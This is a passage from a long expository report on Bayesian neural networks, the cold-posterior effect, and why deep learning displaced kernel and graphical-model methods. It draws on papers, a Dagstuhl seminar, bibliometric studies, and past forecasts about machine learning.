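At *T* = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. A lower temperature gives more probability to the weights that were already most probable. If two settings of the weights have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at *T* = 1, they have about 0.98 and 0.02 at *T* = 0.1. Lowering *T* to 0.1 is roughly equivalent to counting each training example ten times, which violates Bayes' rule.

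Wenzel and colleagues tested this on two tasks: classifying the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a network of about 270,000 weights, and judging whether film reviews on IMDB were positive with another network. For the photographs, they sampled networks using ordinary gradient descent with carefully scaled random noise. They ran through the training images 1,500 times, saved 27 networks along the way, and averaged their predictions.

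At *T* = 1 the average of the 27 networks did worse than one network trained normally, which classified 92.22 per cent of the test photographs correctly. The average did better than that network below about *T* = 0.1, including at *T* = 0.0001. For the film reviews, the best temperatures were between 0.01 and 0.2.

Wenzel and colleagues worked through the possible causes:

- **A bad sampler.** On artificial data, where *T* = 1 is best by construction, their sampler agreed with a slower and more exact one and found no benefit from cooling.
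- **Too few networks.** Extrapolating to an infinite number of samples did not close the gap.
- **Tricks of the trade.** Batch normalisation and randomly altered training images both break the assumptions behind Bayes' rule. A version without them still seemed to prefer cooling, though they called this experiment slightly inconclusive.
- **A bad prior.** Networks drawn at random from the usual Gaussian prior tended to put almost every photograph in the same few classes. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect.

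They suspected that the prior was the cause but could not confirm it. They also found that earlier successes had depended on cooling. Several papers had used temperatures far below 1, one because of a programming mistake and another inadvertently. They knew of no published Bayesian deep learning that worked well at *T* = 1.

### Sixty million passes

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to compute the posterior as accurately as they could, however much computation it took. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape where more probable weights lie lower. The sampler gives the particle a random push, follows it for many tiny steps, and then accepts or rejects its final position. Each step requires computing the slope of the loss over the whole training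 set.

For CIFAR-10, one sample took 70,248 steps. The team ran three chains on 512 of Google's specialised processors, discarding the first 50 samples of each and keeping the next 240. The whole run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data, whereas training fifty networks for 200 passes each would take 10,000 passes.

The resulting average beat a single network and an ensemble of 50 on accuracy and on the probability it gave to the correct labels, for photographs and for film reviews, at *T* = 1. On the reviews, accuracy was lower at every other temperature tested. Izmailov and colleagues attributed the cold-posterior effect largely to data augmentation, the random shifting and mirroring of training images. Training on many versions of each image gives a network more information than a formula based on 50,000 images accounts for, and cooling makes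 up some of the difference. When they turned augmentation off in Wenzel's code, the effect disappeared.

This is a good explanation of the effect for the photographs, but it can't explain every case, because Wenzel's group also found the effect in the film-review network, which used no augmentation. The two groups used different samplers for that network and gave it different priors, with a variance of 1 for Wenzel's group and 1/40 for Izmailov's. Either difference could account for the disagreement.

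Other researchers doubted that *T* = 1 should be treated as special. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argued that the usual priors assume much noisier labels than these benchmarks have. Someone who expects a second annotator to almost always agree with the first should give each label more weight than the standard formula does, and cooling is a crude way to do this.

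A main argument for Bayesian methods was that they should cope better when conditions change, so the results on unfamiliar data were more damaging. Izmailov's team tested their networks on photographs corrupted in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, and the carefully sampled posterior was the least robust of all the methods they compared. On badly corrupted images, a single ordinary network did better. Cooling the posterior, which the team had shown to be unnecessary on clean images, helped considerably.

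*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the samples released by Izmailov and colleagues. On some kinds of corruption, the three chains differed in accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, much more than the variation within a chain. This suggests that each chain had explored a different part of the posterior, so even 60 million passes may have been too few. Izmailov's own checks had found good agreement between chains for 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but very poor agreement for some of the weights.

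Whether the exact posterior of a Bayesian neural network predicts well was still an open question in November 2026, when *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* started from the premise that these networks often predict better when the posterior is cooled, or made more concentrated. An ensemble is the sensible choice for practitioners either way, because the exact posterior takes too much computation to be practical even if it predicts well, and it isn't worth using if it predicts badly.

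### What Bayesians now claim

Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that large-scale AI needs Bayesian deep learning. The 25 authors include Max Welling, co-inventor of the variational autoencoder, and Yee Whye Teh. They say that deep learning research concentrates on accuracy with large sets of images and text, and neglects small data sets, changing conditions and reliable estimates of uncertainty. In their example, from January 2024, two chatbots were asked whether "osmium tetroxide" was the right name for a molecule written in a standard notation. The molecule was sulfuric acid, but both said yes, one with 100 per cent confidence and the other with 90.

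The example shows that confidence estimates were bad, but a posterior over the weights is only one way to improve them. A developer can rescale a model's confidence after training, or use *conformal prediction*, which turns any model's output into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, provided new cases resemble the old ones. Papamarkou and colleagues reply that Bayesian methods can also handle data that depend on one another and can incorporate expert knowledge. They concede that adoption has been slow, mainly because the methods require so much computation, and that it is unclear whether any computationally practical Bayesian method can beat deep ensembles.

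Several of the same people, including Andrew Gordon Wilson, also one of Izmailov's co-authors, met Murphy and Wenzel in November 2024 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. Ghahramani was one of the organisers. The report by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues, *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, says that Bayesian deep learning methods often "underdeliver in terms of real-world impact", and that inflated expectations followed by disappointment may cause researchers to lose faith. The participants debated the motions "Bayes' theorem is broken for making predictions with large models" and "Bayes is useless if we cannot scale to LLMs", and reached no consensus on the first.

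Laurence Aitchison of the University of Bristol, who co-wrote the position paper, argued there that the first stage of training a language model does not need Bayesian methods. If the model sees each passage of text only once, the training loss measures prediction on unseen text, so averaging over many networks has no overfitting to prevent. He said the standard objective is then already equivalent to Bayesian averaging. The argument weakens when training repeats the data, and it does not rule out Bayesian methods for adapting a finished model to a small data set. Eric Nalisnick of Johns Hopkins University went further and asked whether a fully Bayesian network could ever have an advantage. His group had treated only part of a network as uncertain and saw no benefit from extending this to the whole network.

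The participants were most confident that Bayesian methods have an advantage in updating models. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine old knowledge with new data, while a conventional network may need retraining from scratch. The participants admitted that other methods can sometimes estimate uncertainty just as well.

Some cognitive scientists who use Bayes' rule to model human thought see no conflict between it and neural networks. They rely on the vision researcher David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the mechanism that solves it. Bayes' rule gives the ideal solution to the problem of learning from limited evidence, and a neural network is one mechanism that may approximate it. On this view, the success of deep learning is little evidence for or against Bayes' rule as a description of human thought.

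If a language model behaves as though it had a prior, it should make more mistakes when the right answer is a rare piece of text, even on a task with no uncertainty. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested this surprising prediction on GPT-4 in 2023. The model counted letters more accurately when the answer was 30 than when it was 29, and 30 is over four times as common in ordinary writing. This result supports using Bayes' rule to understand networks, but it doesn't show that they should be built differently.

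### Where the methods still work

Gaussian processes still do well where each measurement is expensive, because they estimate their own uncertainty from a handful of results. In *Bayesian optimisation*, a program uses them to decide which experiment to run next:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far.
2. For each possible experiment, compute the predicted result and its standard deviation.
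3. Pick the experiment that scores best on some combination of the two, such as the prediction plus two standard deviations.
4. Run it, add the result and repeat.

Suppose one recipe is close to an earlier success and has a predicted yield of 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a less familiar recipe has a predicted yield of 1.28 with a standard deviation of 0.7. Adding two standard deviations to each prediction gives the first a score of 2.1 and the second 2.68, so the program tries the second. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian processes remain the preferred Bayesian method in scientific discovery. Gaussian processes have also been useful to deep learning. DeepMind used Bayesian optimisation to tune the settings of AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, before the 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The tuning raised AlphaGo's win rate in self-play games from 50 to 66.5 per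 cent.

In statistics, the successors of BUGS are in everyday use. With a *probabilistic programming* language, the user writes a model and the software does the inference. Stan, which Andrew Gelman's group at Columbia University released in 2012, uses the same kind of sampler as Izmailov's team and, like deep learning software, computes the slopes automatically. Researchers at Imperial College London used it in 2020 to estimate how far lockdowns had slowed Covid-19 in 11 European countries. Such models have far fewer unknowns than a neural network, and each one means something to the person reading the result, so the full posterior is worth having.

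TabPFN, from Frank Hutter's group at the University of Freiburg, uses a neural network to imitate Bayesian prediction on tables of data. The group writes a prior as a program that generates artificial tables, then trains a network on millions of them to predict hidden entries from the visible ones. The network that predicts best gives the Bayesian answer under that prior. For example, suppose a coin's bias is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the network sees four flips and must give the probability that the fifth is heads. Over many such coins, when three of the first four flips are heads, the fifth is heads two-thirds of the time. A network trained to minimise its prediction error will learn to answer two-thirds, which is what Bayes' rule gives, without computing a posterior.

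Inference on a new table then takes a single pass. The version the group published in *Nature* in January 2025 handled up to 10,000 rows, and in 2.8 seconds it outperformed a combination of the strongest rival methods tuned for four hours. Like the VAE's encoder, it does most of the computation in advance, during training. Its assumptions are still a prior, however, so it may predict poorly on a table unlike those the generator produces.

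Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a much more ambitious use of Bayesian methods. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own that would explain the world and answer questions about it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by their posterior probability. Neural networks would learn to do both.

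One purpose is to act as a guardrail on other AI systems. Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and put the chance that some action does serious harm at 0.1, 1 and 50 per cent. A system that used only the most likely theory would report a risk of 0.1 per cent. The average weighted by probability is 5.3 per cent, and a cautious operator would block the action. The proposal depends on approximating the posterior over theories well, and the space of theories is much larger than the space of weights that earlier methods failed to handle. If the approximation left out the third theory, the estimated risk would fall to about 0.3 per cent and the operator would not be warned.

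### Prestige and use

A method can lose prestige among machine-learning researchers while others keep using it. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of scientific publications from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine-learning techniques and found them in 4.9 million papers. Logistic regression was the most common, appearing in 11 per cent of those papers. Linear regression and neural networks each appeared in 7 per cent, and deep learning in 4 per cent.

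These figures cover 35 years, which favours older methods. The combined share of linear and logistic regression has been falling since 2016, most clearly in the broad domains of health, life and social sciences, while deep learning has grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole. Regression has not been exciting for decades, but it is still the technique that scientists mention most.

The study doesn't show how Bayesian methods have fared, because its "inference" category covers methods that help a researcher understand a relationship and consists mainly of ordinary regression. It does mention one graphical model, the topic model latent Dirichlet allocation. Méndez Isla and colleagues say that BERTopic, which groups documents by the similarity of their neural network representations, has replaced it as the standard for analysing large collections of text.

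A method's prestige may also affect its later use through teaching. Philipp Hennig of the University of Tübingen told the Dagstuhl seminar that Bayesian nonparametrics, message passing in graphical models and support vector machines are no longer widely taught. He said that lecturers who leave a method out are deciding to let it die. He would like universities to teach different courses from one another so that together they preserve more methods.

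## Why one family displaced another

Most of the evidence about these turnovers so far comes from participants. Counts of published papers provide a check on their memories and supply dates that any explanation has to fit.

### What moved, and when

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus*, examined NeurIPS papers from 1987 to 2019 to see how researchers had treated neural networks and Bayesian methods. Language models did most of the reading:

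1. A topic model sorted the full texts into 30 topics by vocabulary.
2. A language model picked the topics that concerned the relationship between neural networks and Bayesian modelling, and with them the papers to study.
3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 20 multiple-choice questions. One asks whether a paper treats the model's parameters as fixed values or as random variables with a posterior.
4. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered the questions for each paper.
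5. A statistical model looked for answers that tend to occur together. It works much like a topic model, with answers in place of words, and describes each paper as a mixture of five groups of answers.

Three of the five groups made sense.

| Group of answers | When it was prominent at NeurIPS |
|---|---|
| Networks with fixed weights, trained by optimisation, without Bayesian ideas | The early years; out of favour from about 1999 to 2013; rising again from about 2015 |
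| Partial links between the two, such as treating a penalty on large weights as a prior | About 2003 to 2011 |
| Bayesian methods with approximate inference | About 2006 to 2015 |

Gemini rated these three as perfectly consistent and gave the other two 1 and 2 points out of 5. Language models wrote the questions, answered them and judged the results, and Bai and colleagues report no comparison with human readers. They chose this example because they thought the story was already well known. The questions did not cover kernel methods, so the study cannot show how much of the popularity that neural networks lost went to support vector machines.

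The method has one outside check. Bai and colleagues ran it on 200 United Nations speeches from the years around the Iraq war, and it separated those justifying the war from those opposing it. Most of the speeches justifying the war came from countries in the American coalition. When they repeated the analysis on Chinese translations, the topic model picked only 117 of the same 200 speeches, but the overall pattern was similar. The broad shape of the NeurIPS curves is probably right, but the exact years are less reliable.

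*Topic Space Trajectories* (Schaefermeier, Stumme and Hanika, 2020), an older study, found a similar pattern in about 61,000 abstracts from 32 machine-learning conferences and journals. Its program learned 22 topics. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, the three largest were planning and reasoning and two neural-network topics, one about architecture and training and the other about neurons and the brain. All three lost share after 2000, while Bayesian inference and optimisation gained. At NIPS, the architecture topic began to recover in about 2010, somewhat earlier than in the later study.

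Small changes in a topic's share mean little, because the collection of papers changed as new venues joined it and one large AI conference met only every other year. Abstracts also undercount methods that have become common. By 2018, for example, neither neural-network topic took up much of NIPS, but many papers on image recognition or reinforcement learning relied on neural networks.

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) compared NeurIPS and ICML, the two leading general conferences, with ICLR, which LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded in 2013 for deep learning. The topics of the three conferences grew steadily more alike over the next decade. Older machine-learning topics declined at NeurIPS and ICML before they declined in a wider collection of about 580,000 papers.

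An explanation has to cover both why neural networks lost ground among machine-learning specialists in the 1990s and why they regained it between about 2010 and 2015. Most popular explanations date from after the recovery, and their supporters tend to check them only against that event.

### Computing and data

The best-known explanation is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps for a while, but then progress stalls, and a general method that can use more computation overtakes those programs. In 1997, a program relying on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-coded knowledge about words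 and the vocal tract.

If this explains the turnovers, the winning family should contain less hand-built knowledge than the loser, and its lead should grow with data and computing. The recovery of neural networks fits well, since AlexNet learned its features from images while the runner-up used features designed by hand. A later change within deep learning fits too. The vision transformer, which Google researchers published in 2020, has less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network. It was a few percentage points less accurate than a convolutional network of similar size when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but more accurate when trained on 300 million.

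*Magna Alta Doctrina*, an online essay about the foundations of deep learning, gives one reason that deep networks use computation efficiently. Suppose each unit combines two units from the layer below. A unit in the tenth layer then represents a formula with 1,023 steps. Calculating 1,024 such formulas separately takes about a million steps, but a network with 1,024 units in each layer needs only 10,240, because the formulas share intermediate results. Training can therefore search among large formulas without computing each one from scratch.

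Researchers started to use more computation. Dotan and Milli reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that the computing power used to train landmark AI systems doubled about every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. Over five years, the first rate multiplies computing power by about 6 and the second by about 200,000. But the chart covers only landmark results, and spending on this scale may result from enthusiasm as well as cause success.

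The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days. He pointed out that people had designed the convolutional layer to handle objects appearing at different positions in an image, so the favourite example of learning without human knowledge contains a good deal of it. Max Welling, co-inventor of the variational autoencoder, answered that a model needs few built-in assumptions when it has plenty of data, but must rely more on human knowledge when data is scarce.

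Welling's version also fits the 1990s better than Sutton's does. Support vector machines used fixed features and scaled badly with the number of examples, and graphical models contained far more hand-built structure than neural networks did. Yet both gained at the expense of neural networks, which could make better use of computation. Neural networks had not clearly lost on performance either. In the 2014 question session that FastML excerpted, LeCun said that convolutional networks had always held the record on the standard set of handwritten digits, and that the first commercially viable cheque-reading system, deployed in 1996, used one. He was defending his own work, but Cortes and Vapnik's results on the larger digit set also showed their support vector machine only tying with LeNet4.

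Sutton could fairly answer that he is describing the long run, but then he can say which family wins eventually but not when. A researcher in 1998 with a few thousand examples and one ordinary processor had good reason to choose an SVM.

### Luck with hardware

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker of Google argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better in general than its rivals. At first, the available hardware suited neural networks poorly. For decades researchers had general-purpose processors, which carry out a few calculations at a time, and about 30 years passed before a machine could run the essential algorithms at a useful scale. Engineers then built graphics processors for video games, and these turned out to suit neural networks.

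Neural networks run well on chips with hundreds of small processing cores. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 units needs a million multiplications per image, or 128 million for a batch of 128 images. None of these depends on the result of another, so the cores can divide the work almost perfectly. Gibbs sampling, by contrast, redraws one variable at a time, and each draw depends on the one before.

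Graphics processors made training large neural networks much faster. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford reported that a graphics processor cut the training time of a deep belief network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. In 2012 a Google team trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 ordinary machines over three days. A year later Adam Coates and colleagues trained networks of that size in a couple of days on three machines with graphics processors.

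If Hooker is right, a rival with equally suitable hardware would have done about as well. Kernel methods offer some evidence, because graphics processors speed them up too. Bryan Catanzaro and colleagues at Berkeley reported in 2008 that a graphics processor trained SVMs 9 to 35 times faster than a standard program on an ordinary processor. SVMs still lost the big image contests. A table of similarities between every pair of ImageNet's training images would fill about 5.8 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times the memory of one of AlexNet's cards. A program can recompute the similarities as needed, but this takes longer.

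Some graphical models also suit parallel hardware. If each point in an image depends only on its four neighbours, a sampler can colour the points like a chessboard and redraw all the black ones at once, then all the white ones. Topic models are harder to divide up, because each draw changes the word counts that the next draw uses. Izmailov's Bayesian neural networks ran on specialised processors without difficulty, but the method needed far too many passes through the data.

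So hardware was necessary but not sufficient, because the same chips did less for methods whose workload grows faster than the data. Luck played a part in 2012, since nobody had designed game chips with neural networks in mind. It mattered much less afterward, as Google designed its own chips for neural networks and Nvidia advertised one of its processors as the fastest for training them. Hooker's argument may apply better to ideas that arrived later. She gives the example of capsule networks, which Hinton's group proposed in 2017 as an alternative to convolutional networks. Their unusual operations run poorly on chips built for multiplying large matrices.

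### What counted as success

Dotan and Milli question whether deep learning was simply "better" by a standard everyone shared. Researchers committed to different families disagree about which problems matter and under what conditions to test a method, so the choice of test can settle the comparison in advance. Lakatos had made a similar point about physics. Newton's early theory of light explained refraction well and Huygens's explained interference well, so anyone who treated refraction as the decisive test had already chosen Newton.

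Their main evidence is that earlier victories by deep networks had little effect. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team in Switzerland won four computer-vision contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, the last of them ten days before the ImageNet result. The speech results were also public by then, but researchers in other fields paid far more attention to ImageNet.

ImageNet differed from the earlier contests mostly in size. The established test in image recognition, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. That year's ImageNet contest had 1,000 categories and about 1.46 million images, and it ran as a minor "taster" event beside PASCAL. Jia Deng, who led the paper that introduced ImageNet, recalled critics asking why anyone would attempt thousands of objects when programs could not yet recognise one well, an objection few people raised after 2012. Dotan and Milli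 conclude that ImageNet both showed that deep networks did well with a great deal of data and computing and persuaded people that these were the right conditions for judging progress.

Deep learning has social drawbacks that error rates do not measure. Expensive hardware favours rich companies and universities, large data sets raise privacy problems, and training uses a lot of energy. A researcher who cared more about these problems, or about explaining a model's decisions, could reasonably have ranked the families differently in 2012.

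Deep networks also came to win on the older test, PASCAL, which suggests that the change of test was not the only reason for their success. In late 2013 Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley took a network trained on ImageNet, adjusted it on PASCAL's much smaller data set, and beat the previous best result for detecting objects there by more than 30 per cent in relative terms. Dotan and Milli quote a 2019 paper by Simon Kornblith and colleagues, who noted that nobody had systematically tested whether better ImageNet models are also better at other vision tasks. The same paper then tested 16 networks on 12 other image data sets and found that accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy elsewhere were almost perfectly correlated. The networks still needed a large labelled data set at the start, so the argument about costs still holds, but success on ImageNet largely carried over to other image tasks,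 as hoped.

In speech recognition, deep networks beat the older systems with only 24 hours of training speech, so their advantage did not depend entirely on enormous data sets.

Changed standards explain more of the shift in areas where deep learning was weak. A benchmark that counts only correct answers does not measure how well a method estimates uncertainty, which was the main strength of Bayesian methods. Researchers lost interest in those methods because of what they judged important as well as what they measured.

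### Software

Ghahramani thought that simple ideas with working code spread further than his own elaborate method could. If he is right, we would expect attention to a method to grow after usable programs for it appear.

By about 2000, during the earlier shift from neural networks to SVMs, researchers could download free SVM programs such as SVMlight and LIBSVM, which required far fewer decisions from the user than a neural network did.

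The position reversed in the 2010s. LeCun said in 2014 that Facebook, DeepMind and his laboratory at New York University all used Torch, a free package with a neural-network library. Each also had its own fast code for graphics processors, some of it still private. Google and Facebook later released TensorFlow and PyTorch, in which users can change a network's architecture with a few lines of code. Dotan and Milli say that these programs greatly reduced the effort of building a deep-learning model, and that other families benefited much less.

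Software frameworks can explain only part of the shift to deep learning. Krizhevsky wrote his own code for AlexNet, and TensorFlow and PyTorch appeared after most of the ImageNet entrants had already switched. Companies built these frameworks because deep learning was succeeding. The frameworks probably explain why it spread so quickly after about 2015, especially into fields whose researchers would never have written a program for a graphics processor.

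Good software was also not enough to revive every method. Stan became popular among people with small data sets, but it did not bring machine-learning researchers back to hand-built models. Software that computes gradients helped Bayesians most when they used neural networks, as in the variational autoencoder. It helped least with models that have discrete choices, such as the number of tables in a Chinese restaurant process.

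### Careers and conferences

A sociologist might expect a turnover to depend on who has something to lose, since established researchers have skills, students and reputations tied to the old family and newcomers do not. Bao and colleagues tested this on 5,359 researchers who had published at least once at NeurIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012. They tracked their papers at the two conferences from 2003 to 2022 and treated 2013, the year after AlexNet, as the start of the deep learning era.

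They measured how closely a researcher stuck to earlier work, which they call *persistence*. For each person and year, a program collected the titles and abstracts of that year's papers and of all the person's earlier papers at the two conferences. SPECTER2, a neural network trained on scientific literature, turned these texts into lists of numbers that are close together when papers are similar. To keep the comparison fair for someone with two new papers and twelve old ones, the program drew two of the old papers at random, measured the similarity, repeated this 1,000 times and took the average. Scores run from 0 to 100 and averaged about 41. A researcher who applied deep learning to a familiar problem would count as having moved.

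There were two measures of success. *Output* was the number of papers at the two conferences each year. *Citation rank* was the average citation percentile of those papers among all papers at the same conference that year, so 50 is the middle.

Bao and colleagues then estimated an equation of the form

citation rank = *a* × persistence + *b* × persistence (from 2013 only) + controls + researcher's average + year's average

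and a matching one for output. The last two terms mean that the comparison is mostly between a researcher's more and less persistent years, after removing whatever affected everyone in a given year. The controls include the previous year's performance and the number, familiarity and standing of the co-authors.

Before 2013, persistence had no detectable relationship with citation rank. From 2013, ten extra points of persistence were associated with a citation rank about 1.8 points lower and about 0.28 more papers a year. The table breaks down the pattern after 2012, with each row showing the difference from researchers who scored between 30 and 40.

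| Persistence score | Citation rank | Papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | +2.9 | −0.19 |
| 20–30 | +1.4 | −0.09 |
| 40–50 | −1.8 | +0.20 |
| 50–60 | −3.0 | +0.54 |
| 70–80 | −6.9 | +1.81 |
| 80–90 | −8.5 | +3.43 |

Few people were at the extremes. About 60 per cent of the yearly observations fell between 25 and 50, and only 4 per cent above 75.

The full equation explains about 3 per cent of the variation in citation rank, and persistence alone explains 0.4 per cent. Whether a researcher changed direction is therefore almost useless for predicting how well their papers from a given year will do, even though the average effect is statistically clear. The output equation explains about 70 per cent, but a model with only the co-author variables explains 61 per cent.

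To allow for old topics losing readers anyway, Bao and colleagues ranked papers only against others on the same topic in the same year, which reduced the citation effect by about a fifth. The effect also remained when they added the cohort's ICLR papers. But when they matched 926 pairs of researchers who had looked alike before 2013, the difference in citation rank was about one point and could easily be chance, although the more persistent researcher in each pair published on average 0.84 more papers a year.

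People who left the two conferences also complicate the comparison. The number of cohort members publishing there fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 791 in 2013 and 588 in 2015. Bao and colleagues link the slow recovery to the time it takes to adapt, but part of the initial fall comes from the design, since the cohort contains everyone who published even once by 2012. The penalty for persistence is slightly larger if leavers are assumed to have kept their earlier citation ranks, and it disappears if they are assumed to have had no impact. The second assumption is extreme, because other researchers kept citing the leavers' earlier papers, though less often than those of people who stayed.

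The gain in output may be partly due to how persistence was measured. Larger groups of papers tend to look more similar to each other, because the peculiarities of single papers average out. A researcher with ten papers in a year could therefore score as more persistent than one with a single paper, even if neither had changed direction. When Bao and colleagues measured persistence with a topic model instead, the gain in output was smaller but remained.

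The citation penalty was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and grew to its largest value in 2022, so it cannot explain why some researchers moved early. Career incentives may have kept the turnover going and made it hard to reverse, but they did not start it.

The most productive researchers changed direction least, as did members of large, long-standing teams. This was not necessarily out of stubbornness, since staying with their existing work kept their output up. A small group did change direction. Only 65 of the 5,359 researchers submitted a paper to the first ICLR in 2013, but they accounted for about two-thirds of its submissions and 77 per cent of its accepted papers. Founding a conference gave them reviewers who already thought neural networks were worth studying. Such papers had been harder to publish at older venues, and LeCun recalled struggling to get papers on convolutional networks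 into NIPS until about 2007.

Some institutions also gained from the rise of deep learning, while others lost. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences. They used the conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers each kind of institution would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off in 2012. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked from 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those from 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

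Ahmed and Wahed attribute part of the gap to unequal access to computing power. However, their comparison does not separate this effect from other changes in AI after 2012, such as the commercial demand that led firms to hire professors. Whatever the causes, the institutions that gained were those best able to pay for the new family of methods, and they had good reason to keep supporting it.

### How much carried over

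On the continuity view, it is misleading to ask why one family displaced another, because deep learning absorbed its rivals. *Magna Alta Doctrina* bluntly calls the picture of separate competing techniques "not even wrong" and describes deep learning as a combination of the best techniques from Bayesian graphical modelling, neuroscience, optimisation and older AI.

The mathematics gives this view a lot of support. Suppose a model is estimating one unknown average from measurements with noise of variance 1. The current estimate is μ, with variance 0.25, and a new measurement *x* arrives. Bayes' rule moves the estimate to

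μ + 0.2 × (*x* − μ)

A gradient-descent step on half the squared error moves the estimate from μ to μ + η(*x* − μ), where η is the step size. This matches the Bayesian update of the mean if η is 0.2. Bayes' rule also updates the variance, so its next two step sizes are 1/6 and 1/7. In this simple case, gradient descent does the same updating but keeps no record of uncertainty, so the user has to choose the step sizes.

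Deep learning has a similar link to kernel methods. In a 2020 paper, Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington showed that a model trained by gradient descent in very small steps predicts by adding a weighted sum of similarities to its original prediction, with one similarity for each training example. The one-weight model near the start of this report illustrates this. It began at *w* = 1 and learned *w* = 3 from a training example with *x* = 2. For a new input *x*, its original prediction was *x*, the similarity to the training example is 2*x*, and that example's weight in the sum is 1, so the trained model predicts *x* + 2*x* = 3*x*. In a deep network, though, the similarity measure changes during training, and the weights in the sum depend on the new input. An SVM's user chooses the measure beforehand, which is close to LeCun's complaint that kernel methods are "merely glorified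 template matching", with the training examples as fixed templates.

The people overlapped too. LeCun recalled that he worked in the same corridor as the inventors of the SVM at Bell Laboratories and was for a time Vapnik's boss. In 2014 he saw value in graphical models. He liked the idea of Boltzmann machines, though he objected that they did not scale and said he hated sampling. He also listed combining learned representations with structured prediction, the kind of prediction conditional random fields make, among the most promising subjects for newcomers. The diffusion models of the following decade are an even better example of overlap between the families, since their training objective comes from variational inference.

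But researchers' daily work can change a lot even when the ideas are continuous. Few machine-learning researchers still work with an expert to write down a network of named variables. Even *Magna Alta Doctrina* opens with the "sudden sweeping victory" of one camp over another, which suggests displacement rather than a merger.

The career data fit a mixture of the two. Most of the researchers in Bao's cohort neither repeated their earlier work nor abandoned it, and their typical score of about 40 is what we would expect if they brought old problems or techniques into the new family. The scale has no natural cutoff for changing sides, so it can't be used to count how many researchers did.

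## What past turnovers say about forecasting progress

People who explain a past turnover already know which family of methods won, so a forecast is a harder test of understanding, provided it is clear enough to judge right or wrong. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to measure the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and learned little, partly because forecasters often state their predictions too vaguely to judge. But some predictions about machine learning included dates, several of which have passed.

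### Forecasts from the deep-learning years

Michael Jordan of Berkeley predicted a "big-data winter" in *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (Gomes, 2014), an interview given two years after AlexNet. Jordan, who had edited *Learning in Graphical Models* and helped invent latent Dirichlet allocation, said that companies had promised too much and that within two to five years people would conclude that big data had come and gone. He predicted that money for data analysis would then be very hard to get, but that the field would carry on because people needed it.

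No AI winter had come when the window closed in October 2019. The phrase "big data" did go out of fashion, and Gartner dropped it from its chart of emerging technologies in 2015, but research kept growing. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 2,445 main-track papers at five leading AI conferences in 2017 and 5,438 in 2019.

Jordan also remarked that a new wave of neural networks seemed to come every 20 years. The first two waves lasted about 12 years each, the first from Rosenblatt's perceptron to Minsky and Papert's book and the second from the 1986 revival to the late 1990s. The current wave has already lasted 14 years since AlexNet.

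When asked what he would do with a billion dollars, Jordan said he would work on language. As an example, he gave a question that Google's search engine could not answer, about Californian cities that are not near a river. He picked an important problem, but he thought progress would start in a narrow subject such as geography and broaden from there, as computer vision had started with faces. Instead, developers trained language models on text about almost everything and adapted them to particular subjects afterwards.

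Some of his other remarks hold up well. He complained that machine-learning papers seldom put error bars on their predictions and thought that proper methods for this would take decades. Papamarkou and colleagues still had much the same complaint ten years later. In a Reddit question session a few weeks before the interview, excerpted in FastML's *Michael Jordan on deep learning*, he said he expected researchers to build architectures from other modules besides layers of "neurons". The *transformer*, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and most language models use, fits this fairly well. Its main operation, *attention*, processes each word in a passage using information from other words, weighted by their relevance.

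In 2015 a computer-vision researcher who had studied graphical models at Carnegie Mellon University wrote that distributed computing and "graphical thinking" would probably affect data science much more than heavily tuned convolutional networks would. His main example was the company Dato, formerly GraphLab, which Apple bought a year later. Deep networks have had far more influence. He also expected exciting work from combining the two approaches, and diffusion models are a fair example, since they train a neural network on a variational objective.

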